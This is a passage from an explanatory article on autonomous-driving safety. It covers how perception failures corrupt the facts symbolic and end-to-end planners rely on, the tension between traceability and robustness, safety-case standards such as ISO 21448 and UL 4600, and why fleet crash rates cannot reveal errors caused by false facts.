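Damaged sensor data can also lead to wrong plans in end-to-end systems, which have no separate reasoner. A University of Waterloo thesis, *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation*, tested two such systems, UniAD and ST-P3, under 24 conditions that included bad weather, poor lighting, distorted images and failed sensors. When the cameras failed, UniAD detected nothing, while ST-P3 produced noisy detections of objects that weren't there.

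With an empty object list, a symbolic reasoner would have no reason to stop, while invented objects could make it stop or swerve unnecessarily. A single fallback rule might not suit both failures, and the thesis likewise recommends safety measures specific to each architecture.

The thesis also describes a warning model trained to predict when the risk was rising from the systems' intermediate outputs. Outputs from early stages, close to perception, were the most informative. The warning model worked reliably in milder conditions when it was trained on severe ones, but failed badly in severe conditions when it was trained on mild ones. End-to-end systems with intermediate outputs can therefore give some warning of a perception failure, but developers have to train the warning model on severe enough conditions.

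### What the symbolic interface loses

Critics of symbolic interfaces argue that a short list of facts leaves out information the planner could have used. The traffic-light study offers some evidence for this. It compared three ways of adding traffic-light information to the end-to-end planner VAD on nuScenes recordings.

| Planner | Collision rate at 3 seconds | Distance from the recorded path at 3 seconds |
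| --- | --- | --- |
| VAD alone | 0.41% | 1.05 m |
| Stop for any red light within 30 metres | 0.76% | 1.43 m |
| Stop only for red lights that apply to the car's lane | 0.35% | 1.07 m |
| Learned features for lights, signs and lanes | 0.26% | 0.92 m |

The first rule treats every nearby red light as if it applied to the car's own lane, which is the wrong-relation error described earlier. It nearly doubled the collision rate, though some of that increase may come from the test itself, since recorded cars can't react when the simulated one stops unexpectedly. Adding information about which lane each light controlled eliminated the increase. Giving the planner learned features instead of a fixed command to stop improved the results further.

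The comparison isn't entirely fair to rules, because the last planner received further training and information about signs as well as lights. The main experiments also used human labels to link lights to lanes. A real car would have to work out those links itself, and the paper acknowledges that detection and distance errors may affect the plan.

Structured facts can also supplement the other information a learned driver uses. *GraphPilot* (2025) trained LMDrive, a language-model-based driving system, with descriptions of objects and their relations. In closed-loop tests, LMDrive's measure of vehicle collisions fell from 2.83 to 1.17, while the share of each route it completed rose slightly, from 54.8% to 56.1%. Another version had even fewer infractions, but it completed only 48.2% and ran out of time more often. Collision counts are hard to interpret without the distance covered, because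 a car that makes less progress has fewer chances to hit anything.

### What the interface makes traceable

The main argument for keeping the facts explicit is that engineers can trace a bad decision to either the detector or the rules. Zheng and colleagues propose proofs for the top-level programs, plus monitoring and error-propagation analysis for the parts that contain neural networks.

*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) trains language-based driving models on the recorded steps of a rule-based planner, including which constraints applied and which manoeuvres the planner rejected. This reduced the average error of the predicted path by 45% in one camera setup. The paper similarly argues that developers and regulators can then follow the model's reasoning, but all of its tests were open-loop and used simulated data.

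A written reason is useful only if the car acted on it. *Commit2Drive* (2026) compares the stated decisions of MindDrive, another language-based driver, with its planned paths. The two differed in 94% of frames on one simulated route and 44% on another. An engineer who relied on the stated decisions would often have investigated a manoeuvre that the car never planned. Two routes can't establish how common this is, but they show that readable output doesn't guarantee traceable behaviour.

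Commit2Drive's design ties the planned path to the decision. In one test, explicit rules issued the decision at 7,375 steps, and the planned path followed it at 7,372 of them. That is strong evidence of traceability, but if perception is wrong and a false fact triggers a rule, the planned path will almost certainly follow the resulting decision. A looser connection might have allowed other evidence to override the mistake.

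The two arguments therefore conflict. A reasoner that depends entirely on its facts is easy to audit but also easily misled. Giving the planner extra sensor information may protect it from a missing fact, but then the fact list no longer fully explains what the car did. Tests with corrupted facts could measure how often the extra information prevents a bad decision and how often it overrides a good one.

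### How a safety case treats weak perception

Developers can combine such tests with proofs, calculations and road data in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. For the crossing program, a proof can support the claim that the rules always stop the car when the facts include a pedestrian. Developers also need test data from the conditions in which the car will drive to support the claim that perception reports pedestrians often enough and early enough.

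ISO 26262, the vehicle electronics standard, deals mainly with malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough. Under this standard, a detector that misses pedestrians against low sun has a functional insufficiency, and the low sun is a triggering condition. Developers look for such conditions, reduce the risk from those they know, and test for others. Testing for unknown conditions is harder because developers can't tell from a list of known ones what is missing.

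ISO/PAS 8800 gives guidance on AI components in road vehicles, including their training data and their monitoring after release. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address. It doesn't prescribe sensors or a passing score, so developers have to justify their own choices and keep checking their assumptions once the cars are in use. For example, if developers assume in a safety case that two sensors rarely miss the same pedestrian, they should measure how often this happens.

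SMIRK, a research prototype from Sweden, has a published safety case for its machine-learning component. It is an emergency braking system for pedestrians, which its developers built and tested in a simulator. The radar detects an object on a collision course, and a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A further component, called a safety cage, rejects images that look too different from the training data. In ASP, the logic would look roughly like this:

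```
brake(T) :- collision_course(O, T), pedestrian(O, T), not unfamiliar(T).
```

SMIRK's safety cage protects against needless emergency braking. When the camera image is unfamiliar, the cage blocks the braking rule, and the human driver remains responsible for stopping. The same design would be dangerous in a driverless car, because nobody would brake when the image was unusual. The safety evidence for SMIRK therefore doesn't automatically apply to another vehicle that uses the same detector. It applies to a system with a driver, in the limited set of simulated conditions that the safety case specifies.

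Regulators ask for parts of a safety argument. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, and the EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles both require authorities to examine the manufacturer's safety documentation and test the vehicle. In the United States, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. These measures apply whether or not the software uses symbolic facts, so manufacturers must decide for themselves how to show that a wrong fact won't cause a crash.

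### Why a good crash rate doesn't isolate the failure

In Waymo's published comparisons, its driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. This is important evidence about the safety of the whole service. But a fleet can have a low crash rate because it avoids crashes caused by speeding, fatigue and drinking, and still have a serious weakness in how it handles wrong facts.

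Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles and has 200 injury crashes, 4 because the planner trusted a false fact. A software update then triples crashes of that kind to 12 over the next 200 million miles, raising the total to 208. Chance alone would typically move the total by about 14 in either direction, so nobody could detect the change from the crash rate.

Some errors don't appear in crash statistics. Waymo reported no collisions from its cars illegally passing school buses or repeatedly entering closed freeway lanes, yet both problems led to recalls. A crash rate averaged over many months also mixes software versions, roads and weather. Waymo's school-bus problem began with a single release, and a fleet's average changes when it stops using freeways, even if its perception hasn't improved.

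Nascimento and colleagues examined the crash reports that companies sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2025. They found that intersections were among the most common crash locations, and the most common for crashes in which the vehicle was moving and someone reported an injury. But the reports don't adjust for how much the cars drive through intersections, so they can't show that intersections are especially dangerous for these cars.

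To measure how often perception errors change a driving system's decisions, a company would have to save the facts behind each decision, work out afterwards what was actually on the road, and rerun the planner with the corrected facts. It could then count every decision that changed, including the many that ended without a crash, and divide by the miles driven. That rate would rise after a bad update long before the crash rate did.
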